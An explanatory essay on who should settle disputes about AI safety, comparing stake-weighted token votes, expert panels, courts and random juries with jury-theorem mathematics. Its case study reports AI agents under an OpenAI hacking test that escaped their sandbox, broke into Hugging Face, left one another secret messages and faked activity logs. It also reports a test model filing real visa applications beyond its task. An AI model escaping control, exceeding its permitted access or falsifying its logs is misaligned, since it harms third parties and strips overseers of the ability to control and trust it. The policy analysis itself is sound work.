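# Stake-weighted and expertise-weighted ways of settling disputes about AI safety

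## What is in dispute when people disagree about AI safety

People who build, regulate or use artificial intelligence often disagree about whether a system is safe enough, or whether something that went wrong counts as a safety incident. When a legal duty or product release depends on the answer, an adjudicator (a person, body or procedure) has to settle the dispute. For now, the adjudicator for AI is mostly the company that built the system, with a government office playing a smaller role. Other fields have settled comparable disputes through expert panels, courts, randomly selected juries and votes weighted by money.

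A case from July 2026 shows what such an adjudicator would have to decide. AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the state's law on serious AI incidents did not cover the break-in.

### The break-in and the threshold

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers so that the results would be accurate. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside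 OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on August 10, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

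California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

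Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), resulting in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized;
3. death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control over such a model;
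4. deception by such a model against its developer, aimed at getting around the developer's controls or monitoring, if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

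The July events match much of this language. No human directed the cyberattack, and the models had evaded OpenAI's control. But nobody died or was injured, so the clauses on weights and on loss of control don't apply, and no reported harm came near 50 casualties or a billion dollars.

The remaining clause, on deception, requires no injury and is easy to overlook. The Assembly's background paper summarized the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or damage above $1 billion, and KQED described it in much the same way. Yet the research nonprofit METR found in an outside investigation, published in late August after Snow had spoken, that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED also took the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which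 most naturally means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A court might read the exclusion more broadly. Otherwise, the duty to report would depend on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", for which the act sets no numerical threshold.

The Office of Emergency Services did not address any of this in its later statement to Mission Local, saying only that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Officials may well have been right about the threshold, but their conclusion depended on judgment much more than the phrase "did not meet the threshold" suggests.

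### Four questions in one dispute

People who disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was a reportable incident may disagree about what happened, whether it fits a definition, how large the risk is, or how much risk is acceptable. These questions need different kinds of evidence, and an adjudicator who is good at one may have no particular expertise in the others.

*What happened* is a question of fact, even when nobody outside the company can answer it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew about its agents, and when, was still an open question. The company had acknowledged irregular activity as early as May, but the outside investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. The answer is presumably in logs and internal messages.

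People can agree on the facts of an event and still dispute *whether it fits a definition*. In 2026, a model under test at Anthropic, a large developer, was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had hacked the model, and it had not broken into anything. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that the episode closely resembles a "control incident" under voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies published in October. That guidance covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The same episode would almost certainly not count as an incident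 under SB 53.

Whether an event counts as an AI incident depends on the definition used, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The paper's own working definition includes both events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. The European Union's AI Act uses a different test, for "serious incidents". Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that this test covers the Hugging Face attack, although non-binding guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

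| Definition | What makes an event an incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; or deception of the developer that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Officials said no |
| AI Act, European Union | Death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property | Unclear; OpenAI reported it anyway |
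| US federal guidance, voluntary | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Appears to fit |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* | Real-world harm, or an event that could have led to it | Fits |

Judging *how large the risk is* means estimating the likelihood of events that mostly have not happened yet. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that it had not done so for its newest models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether OpenAI broke a promise is a question about facts and wording. The underlying question is how likely those models are to escape control, and without the assessments outsiders had little to check the company's view against.

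*How much risk is acceptable* is a question about values and about who bears the consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such safeguards come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Others favored different limits. In September three state lawmakers called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Two people could agree on the probability of another breakout and still disagree about whether to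 accept the risk, because delay would hurt one of them and a break-in would hurt the other.

An incident judgment is a ruling on whether an event happened and whether it meets a stated definition of an incident. A safety judgment is a ruling on whether a system's risk is acceptable or has crossed a stated threshold. The two cannot always be separated in practice. For example, an official who applies SB 53's clause on deception has to judge risk in order to classify an event. The distinction still matters when choosing an adjudicator. It makes sense to look for the most accurate judge of what happened or how likely something is, but there is no fact about acceptable risk for a judge to get right, so the dispute becomes about who is entitled to decide.

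### Who decides now

Under SB 53, a large developer makes the first decisions about risk. It writes its own safety framework, sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses whether a model has reached them. It is also the first to judge whether an event counts as a reportable incident, because its report to the state must explain why the incident qualifies. If it concludes that an event does not qualify, it files no report. Members of the public may also report incidents, but they would have to know about them.

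*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weak point. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own safety framework and was the first to apply it to its models. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that the company had released a model that triggered the framework's "high risk" cybersecurity threshold, apparently without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the framework called for (Fortune, 2026).

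Regulators see only part of the evidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. They go to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even those copies may omit whatever a company calls a trade secret. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of leading developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that California's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI for more detail about model security after the break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November. The EU's AI Office received a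 report from OpenAI, judged it insufficient and opened its own investigation.

Some events never reach a regulator. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers went back through their records and quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' infrastructure. Disclosure can also come late. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

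Other events become known but fit no legal category. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, illustrates both gaps with the Hugging Face case. California required no report. The EU received one, but its rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigation of the serious ones. It also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, because without these it may be impossible to establish what happened.

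Wider definitions would bring more events before an adjudicator, but the adjudicator would not necessarily be better. New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours at the start of 2027 while keeping essentially California's definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said of the present rule at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

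### Four adjudicators

Most of the evidence on the alternatives comes from prediction markets, drug regulation, ordinary litigation and content moderation, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

In a *stake-weighted vote*, each ballot counts in proportion to the money or tokens the voter has locked up, and the voter can lose part of that sum as a penalty, called slashing. Some prediction markets, where people bet on future events, settle contested outcomes this way. They may use an optimistic oracle, a system that accepts a proposed answer without a vote unless someone posts a deposit to challenge it. Such a vote would suit a question like whether an OpenAI agent entered another company's servers before a given date.

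An *expertise-weighted judgment* gives more say to people who know more. It either selects participants by their credentials, as with the advisory panels that drug regulators convene, or weights each person's opinion by their measured accuracy. Applying this to AI is awkward because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

*Courts* rule on claims that a party brings, usually after something has gone wrong. Each side presents evidence, and a judge or trial jury decides whether the defendant breached a legal duty. Courts can compel documents and testimony, which matters a great deal when the developer holds the logs. But they answer only the question in the lawsuit, which may differ from whether a system is safe.

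A *random jury* is a group of ordinary people, drawn by lot, who hear evidence and then decide or advise. Trial jurors are also drawn by lot, but a judge controls what they hear and instructs them on the law. A random jury can work outside the courts and consider broader questions, such as how much risk from AI testing the public should tolerate.

### Two kinds of stake and three measures

The word "stake" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. A *financial stake* is money or tokens that a voter locks up and can lose. An *affected interest* is what a person stands to gain or lose from the decision, whether or not they put up money. A company that kept private data on Hugging Face in July 2026 had an affected interest in how California classified the break-in, but no financial stake. A stranger with tokens locked in a vote on that question would have had a financial stake and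 perhaps no other reason to care. OpenAI had a large affected interest and could also have afforded a large financial stake. A stake-weighted vote counts only financial stakes, so the claim that it gives power to "those with the most at stake" may be false if it means the people most affected by the decision.

Accuracy cannot be the only standard for comparing adjudicators when some questions have no correct answer and some adjudicators have something to gain from the decision.

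*Capture* occurs when a party with an interest in an adjudicator's rulings controls or steadily biases the adjudicator. Bribery is a crude way to do this, but a shared pool of staff can be a subtler source of capture. Among the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. These moves don't prove bias, but they do show that regulators and developers recruit from the same small pool.

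*Perceived legitimacy* is how far people accept that an adjudicator has the right to decide, even when they dislike the ruling. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed one would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Someone can agree with him, think SB 53's threshold is far too high, and still accept that the Office of Emergency Services should be the body that applies it. Anger at a ruling is therefore weak evidence that people reject the adjudicator's right to make it.

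*Participation rate* is the share of those entitled or invited to decide who actually do so, and it can't be interpreted without knowing the denominator. If 10,000 people hold a million tokens between them, and 200 of them vote with 600,000 tokens, participation is 2 percent of holders and 60 percent of tokens. Suppose the organizers of a random jury send letters to 10,000 people, 400 volunteer, the organizers draw 40 of them by lot, and 38 attend every session. Participation is 4 percent of those invited if it means volunteering. If it means attending every session, it is 95 percent of those drawn and 0.38 percent of those invited. An advocate of either method could choose a flattering figure without saying anything false. The 60 percent and the 4 percent are not comparable, because one is a share of tokens and the other is a share of people.

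## When unequal votes give better answers than equal ones

When a question has a right answer, the accuracy of a ruling depends on each judge's competence (the probability p of answering a given yes-or-no question correctly), whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and how much each vote counts. Twenty people who all rely on the same bad report can do worse than one person who checked it, so high participation alone does not make a ruling correct. Equal votes are best under some conditions and very unequal votes under others, though even the best unequal weights are usually spread much more evenly than money.

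### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first result of this kind in 1785. Suppose that an odd number N of judges vote on a yes-or-no question and that all of them have the same competence p. The majority is right whenever more than half of the judges are right, which happens with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

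Here $p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$ is the probability that one particular set of k judges is right and everyone else is wrong. The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of that size, and the sum runs over every k large enough to make a majority.

With three judges at p = 0.8, the chance that all three are right is 0.512 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.384, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. A majority of eleven judges at p = 0.6 is right about 75% of the time, which is better than any one of them but worse than a single judge at 0.8. As long as p is above one half, adding judges brings the majority's chance of being right closer to 1. Below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of eleven judges at 0.4 is right only about 25% of the time.

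The theorem depends on strong assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) examines in detail. There has to be a correct answer that does not depend on how anyone votes. The judges' errors have to be independent, so that one judge being wrong makes another no more or less likely to be wrong. And p has to exceed one half. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, applies the theorem to votes by holders of crypto tokens and makes explicit a further assumption, that all the voters want the correct answer to win.

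A judgment about an incident can meet the first condition, at least when the dispute is about what happened. Whether it meets the others depends on who is judging and what evidence they have.

### The best weights for unequal judges

Condorcet assumed that every judge is equally likely to be right. Real panels mix strong and weak judges, and giving them equal votes wastes information. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five independent judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one strong judge decide alone. But if each strong judge gets a third of the vote and each weak judge a ninth, accuracy rises to 92.7%. Under these weights, the strong judges win whenever they agree, and a majority of the weak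 judges breaks the tie when they don't.

Shapley and Grofman and, independently, Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the weights that give a group the best chance of being right:

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction is the judge's odds of being right. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely. If a judge who is right 90% of the time votes yes, the odds in favor of yes become 9 to 1. If a judge who is right 60% of the time then votes no, those odds shrink by a factor of 1.5, to 6 to 1. Each independent vote multiplies or divides the odds in this way, and the group should answer yes if the final odds are better than even. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best procedure is to weight each vote in proportion to the logarithm of the judge's odds.

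A judge who is right with probability 0.9 has weight log 9, and a judge at 0.6 has weight log 1.5. The ratio is about 5.4 in any base, so one judge at 0.9 should outvote five judges at 0.6 who disagree with her, but not six. A judge at 0.5 gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because his vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

A judge's weight depends only on her own competence, but her influence on the result also depends on the other judges' weights. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three judges whose probabilities of being right are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best rule is to let the third judge decide alone, since her weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. If the first judge improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority vote.

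Setting these weights requires an estimate of p, which normally takes a record of past answers that later events confirmed or refuted. Forecasters can build such a record on elections or AI benchmark scores, but nobody has one on AI systems causing mass casualties. Small errors in the estimates may not matter much, though. In the five-judge example, the unequal weights beat an equal vote as long as the two favored judges are right more than about 65% of the time. If they are no better than the other three, accuracy falls only from 68% to 67%. The drop is small because neither favored judge can outvote the other four.

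Dishonesty can make a panel much less accurate. Nitzan and Paroush assume that the judges have identical objectives, which is plausible for the managers of one firm but not for a panel that includes an AI developer and its critics. Shapley and Grofman describe a panel of three in which one member is certain to be wrong, perhaps because someone has deceived or bribed him. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right only when both are, which happens 81% of the time. With three honest judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 97% of the time.

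### When money could stand in for competence

Weighting votes by financial stake can improve accuracy only if people with larger stakes tend to be better judges. Part of the method's appeal is that money is easier to measure than competence.

Large token holders might be better informed than small ones, because they have more reason to study the question. Strnad points out that small token holders have little incentive to become informed, since doing so takes time and their votes are very unlikely to change the result. Tsoukalas and Falk (2020), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, model a platform whose users vote on the quality of something and whose tokens gain value when the collective estimate is accurate. Users with more tokens generally work harder to inform themselves, but they do so because they own more of an asset whose value depends on accuracy. The same pattern appears in the model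 when every vote counts equally.

Weighting votes by stake can make the result less accurate, because a well-informed user may hold few tokens. In the model, users who understand the system can correct for this by deliberately misreporting their estimates, but the correction is complete only if every user does so. When some users report what they believe, equal weights are generally more accurate. The model covers estimates on a continuous scale, so it applies better to estimating how likely a system is to escape control than to deciding whether an incident took place.

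Losses could also weed out careless judges over time. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) studies bettors who follow the Kelly rule, betting the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Suppose two bettors start with $100 each, and one thinks an event has an 80% chance while the other thinks 20%. The market price settles at the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 50%. If the event happens, the first bettor ends up with $160 and the second with $40, and the next price will give four times as much weight to the first bettor's opinion as to the second's. Wealth moves between them exactly as Bayes' law (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) would shift confidence from one forecaster to the other.

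This works only if something outside the market keeps revealing who was right. A bet on whether a company will release a model by March can be checked in March, but when a vote settles a dispute, the vote itself supplies the answer. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, describes an arbitration system for the Solana blockchain, a shared public ledger, in which jurors who vote against the final ruling lose part of their stake. This penalty drives out careless jurors if the majority is usually right, but it penalizes the jurors who were right when the majority is wrong.

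Even if richer voters are more competent, weighting votes in proportion to money gives the richest too much weight. To deserve twenty times the weight of a judge who is right 60% of the time, a voter would have to be right 99.97% of the time, and token holdings often differ by much more than twentyfold. Schuh does not treat money as evidence of skill, writing that "Stake admits keys, not qualifications." In Accord, a larger stake raises a person's chance of being selected for a jury, but each juror has one vote. A court that wants competent jurors can also require a credential.

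### What concentration costs

Suppose five token holders are each right with probability p = 0.7 and make independent errors. If they hold equal amounts, the majority is right 84% of the time. If one holds more than half of the tokens, that holder decides every vote, and accuracy falls to 70%.

Accuracy can fall well before anyone has a majority. If the largest holder has 40% of the tokens and the others have 15% each, the largest needs only one ally to win, and the group is right 77% of the time. *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) shows that, in general, equally competent voters are most likely to reach a correct decision when all their votes have equal weight.

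A voter could deserve a majority of the votes if she is much more competent than the others. In a group of five where the other four are each right 70% of the time, she should decide alone only if she is right at least about 97% of the time.

A large holder who cared only about the right answer could undo some of the damage by leaving tokens unused. Strnad finds that this "partial abstention" performs well compared with letting voters delegate their votes to someone else. But it works in his model because voters know how reliable their own information is and all want a correct ruling. OpenAI would be unlikely to leave most of its tokens unused in a dispute over whether it had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

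### Experts who make the same mistakes

Voting power can be concentrated in an expert panel even when every member has one vote. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority will be right 90% of the time. Suppose five of them trained in the same research group, work for the same company and always reach the same conclusion. Those five control the result, so the panel is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single expert.

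Shapley and Grofman suggest treating correlated voters as a bloc. The organizer works out how accurate the bloc is as a whole and gives it the weight a single judge of that accuracy would get. In this example, the five colleagues would count as one judge with an accuracy of 0.7 alongside the four independent experts, and the panel's accuracy would rise to 84%.

Experts' errors can be correlated even when the experts don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot can stop one vote from affecting another, but people who share evidence, concepts or methods will still tend to be wrong on the same occasions.

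Shared evidence is probably the most serious version of this problem for AI. Suppose every member of a panel relies on the developer's own test report. The report is sound nine times in ten, and each expert then has an 80% chance of being right. When it is misleading, that chance drops to 20%. Overall, each expert is right 74% of the time. A majority of eleven independent experts with that accuracy would be right 96% of the time, but a majority of eleven who share the report would be right only 89% of the time. Adding experts can't raise this above 90%, because a larger panel is more likely to follow the report, which is misleading 10% of the time.

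The numbers are invented, but the ceiling comes from a revised jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under this theorem, the facts available to a group can sometimes be misleading, and even an enormous group can do no better than those facts permit. For example, twice as many outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in would still not have learned what OpenAI knew before the period they could examine.

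Discussion gives each panel member more evidence, but it also makes their evidence, and therefore their errors, more similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that discussion usually improves judgment, though it acknowledges that groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

### Power in proportion to affected interest

There is also a moral argument for unequal votes that doesn't depend on accuracy. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. By stakes they mean the interests a decision affects, understood in terms of human flourishing rather than narrowly as money.

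Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that equal votes show equal respect only when a decision affects everyone to roughly the same degree. Otherwise a majority with little to gain can impose a heavy loss on a few people. Suppose a project would take 10 units of well-being from one person and give two others 2 units each. An equal vote approves it two to one. If each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's gain or loss, the project loses 10 to 4, and total well-being is higher as a result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this weighting selects the option with higher total well-being whenever people vote for their own interests and the weights are recalculated for each pair of options. The units can also be defined so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

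Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that it is often possible to know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. A company with private data on Hugging Face, for example, might have wanted a strict reporting rule after the break-in, or it might have been developing AI agents and wanted a lenient one. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes precisely enough to weight votes would already know the best option and would not need a vote.

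In that dispute, the principle would give power to Hugging Face's customers whether or not they had put up any money. But it would also give OpenAI a substantial share, since a stricter rule would take OpenAI time and money to follow. When a decision might put the general public in mortal danger, nearly everyone has a large stake, so the principle would again give people nearly equal votes.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) want votes to reflect how strongly a decision affects each person, although they reject extra weight for the worse-off. This view gives little support to weighting votes by financial stake. They accept that rich people could sometimes gain votes through their property and investments, but argue that the amount of money at stake need not match the strength of the interest. A poor community that might lose a site important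 to its way of life could have a stronger claim than a billionaire with a large investment.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention shareholder votes as an example of power in proportion to stakes. That makes sense for decisions that mainly affect the value of the shares, and token holders could make a similar case for running their own project. But that case would not give them a claim to decide which AI incidents a company has to report to the public.

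### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

Affected interest may justify extra votes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey say expertise does not, because knowing more does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. In their view, experts may have more influence than others but should get it by persuading voters. They allow an exception for decisions in which everyone has the same interests and people differ only in what they know.

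The philosopher David Estlund has developed the best-known argument that expertise alone does not justify power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund argues that this basis must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are merely mistaken. Such people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

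The hardest case for Estlund (2003) is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he accepts that education helps people govern well. But he argues that educated people may share biases of race, class or some other kind that cancel out the benefit, and that a reasonable person could therefore reject the scheme. His objection resembles the problem of correlated errors, and it applies readily to AI, where so many experts work for developers. A member of the public could accept that they are real experts and still object to giving them extra votes.

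The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in a debate with Estlund that majorities boss people around too. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he meant "What makes you boss?" as a real question, which sometimes has a good answer. His model is the jury trial. Others have a duty to respect even a wrong verdict, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. A coin flip would be just as fair, but nobody would feel bound by it. On this view, an adjudicator has to be fairly accurate, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one available.

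Estlund's argument is about governments that coerce people, so it has less force when the parties have chosen their adjudicator. Two companies could agree by contract to let an expert panel or a token vote decide whether an AI agent had caused a breach. Their consent would give the panel or vote authority over them, as a patient's consent does for a doctor. But it would not bind people outside the contract, and an unsafe AI system could harm many of them.

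### Why accuracy does not settle how much risk to accept

All the accuracy results assume that there is a correct answer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether questions of value have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems could in principle apply to moral questions if there were moral facts that did not depend on the vote. But even then, no later event would reveal whether a panel had chosen the correct level of risk. Without such a check, there is no obvious way to estimate anyone's competence on the question, and so no way to calculate the weights.

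The correct answer can also be defined differently. Shapley and Grofman suggest that, where no independent answer exists, it could mean whatever a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. A well-drawn random jury might be good at finding that out, but it would be measuring what people want. Strnad suggests that for some token projects the right decision is arguably the one that maximizes the token's market price. For AI safety, this definition would leave out harm to people who hold no tokens, unless that harm affected the price.

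Shapley and Grofman point out that some disputes that look like conflicts of values are really about consequences. Two people who disagree about releasing an AI model may agree once they settle how likely it is to escape control. The theorems can help with that estimate, but not with a disagreement about whether faster medical research is worth a 1% chance of a serious breach.

The value judgment also affects how large a majority to require. The formula for the best weights treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, show how the best majority requirement depends on the group's size and ability and on its initial bias toward the status quo. A similar calculation works for releasing an AI system. Suppose that eleven independent judges, each with a 60% chance of being right, vote on whether the system is safe, that safe and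 dangerous start out equally likely, and that releasing a dangerous system would be nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. The panel should approve release only if the odds of safety are better than 9 to 1. A vote of eight to three gives odds of only 7.6 to 1, so approval takes nine votes. If releasing a dangerous system were only twice as bad, seven votes would be enough. How much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to block a safe one depends on how much weight to give the people each error would hurt, not on the judges' competence.

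## How stake-weighted votes reach a ruling

UMA is an online service that settles questions of fact by a stake-weighted vote among holders of its crypto token. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on elections, wars and product launches. UMA's voters decide when bettors disagree about what happened, and they don't have to know anything about the subject. UMA relies on small rewards and penalties to make them look for the right answer, and on the price of its token to make a false ruling too expensive to buy. Both safeguards would be weaker in a dispute about AI, where the evidence can take weeks to examine and a favorable ruling could be worth more than all the UMA tokens in existence.

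### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a Polymarket market asks whether an AI agent belonging to OpenAI entered another company's servers by mid-July 2026. Under the rules that Polymarket and UMA publish, a dispute over the answer would go through these steps:

1. *Proposal.* Someone proposes an answer, say "no", and puts down a deposit, typically $750.
2. *Challenge window.* For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, "no" becomes the ruling, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward.
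3. *Reset.* If someone does challenge it, the market starts again with a new proposal and a new window.
4. *Debate.* If someone challenges the second proposal as well, the question goes to the token holders. For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and arguments in UMA's chat channels.
5. *Secret vote.* Token holders have 24 hours to submit their votes in scrambled form.
6. *Reveal.* They have another 24 hours to show what they voted for.
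7. *Ruling.* An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it.

A dispute that goes to a vote takes four to six days to resolve. UMA reports that it settles 99.8% of questions without a vote.

The deposits give people a reason to be careful. According to UMA's *FAQs*, a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's deposit and an unsuccessful one loses her own. With deposits of $750, she can win $375 or lose $750, so a challenge pays only if she is more than two-thirds sure of winning (unless she also has a bet on the outcome). This favors the first proposer when evidence is hard to get. For several days in July 2026, for example, nobody had connected the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's test, so a proposal of "no" would probably have gone unchallenged and become final after two hours.

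After the reset, UMA's voters still rule on the first disputed proposal, but the market uses the result of the replacement round instead, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the code linking the two services. The second round lets people correct a premature proposal without waiting for a vote.

On some Polymarket markets, only approved proposers can now propose an answer, although Polymarket's documentation says that anyone can. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) describes the list of approved proposers, who were chosen for their past accuracy. It had 177 accounts by November 2025. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. This suggests that a system designed to work without gatekeepers works better when someone checks the proposers' records.

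To vote in secret, a token holder runs her vote and a random number through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then submits the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the vote from the fingerprint. In the reveal period she publishes the vote and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same fingerprint. The secrecy stops lazy voters from copying others, but it doesn't stop a voter from selling her vote. She can show a buyer her vote and number before the reveal, as Schuh points out about a similar ballot.

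The 65% threshold applies to staked tokens, including those whose owners don't vote. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* put the total stake at 19.8 million tokens in June 2026, when CryptoSlate counted about 90.7 million in circulation. An answer could therefore win with 12.9 million tokens, or 14% of those in circulation. According to UMA's FAQs, an attacker needs 65% of "all UMA tokens", a much larger number.

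If no answer reaches the threshold, or fewer than five million tokens vote, the question rolls over to the next round. *DVM 2.0*, UMA's description of the voting system it introduced in 2023, adds that a question can be deleted after rolling over four times. Anyone with more than 35% of the stake can block every ruling this way, which might be enough for an AI developer that would be content with no ruling.

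### What a vote pays

UMA token holders currently earn about 17% a year in new tokens just for staking. Each wrong or missed vote costs them 0.1% of their stake, which UMA divides among the voters on the winning side.

Suppose that 20 million tokens are staked, of which 14 million vote yes, 2 million vote no and 4 million don't vote. "Yes" wins with 70% of the staked tokens. UMA takes 6,000 tokens from the no voters and non-voters and gives them to the yes voters. A yes voter with 10,000 tokens gains about 4.3, and a no voter or non-voter with 10,000 loses 10. At the price CoinMarketCap listed on December 4, 2026, about 20.5 cents per token, the difference between those two outcomes is about $2.90.

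Because the winning side must have at least 65% of the stake, this difference cannot exceed about 0.154% of what a voter has staked. A voter with a tenth of all staked UMA, worth about $400,000, could gain at most about $625 by switching from the losing side to the winning one. That is plenty for checking a football score, but it would not cover an expert's fee for reading weeks of agent logs, even if the developer provided them.

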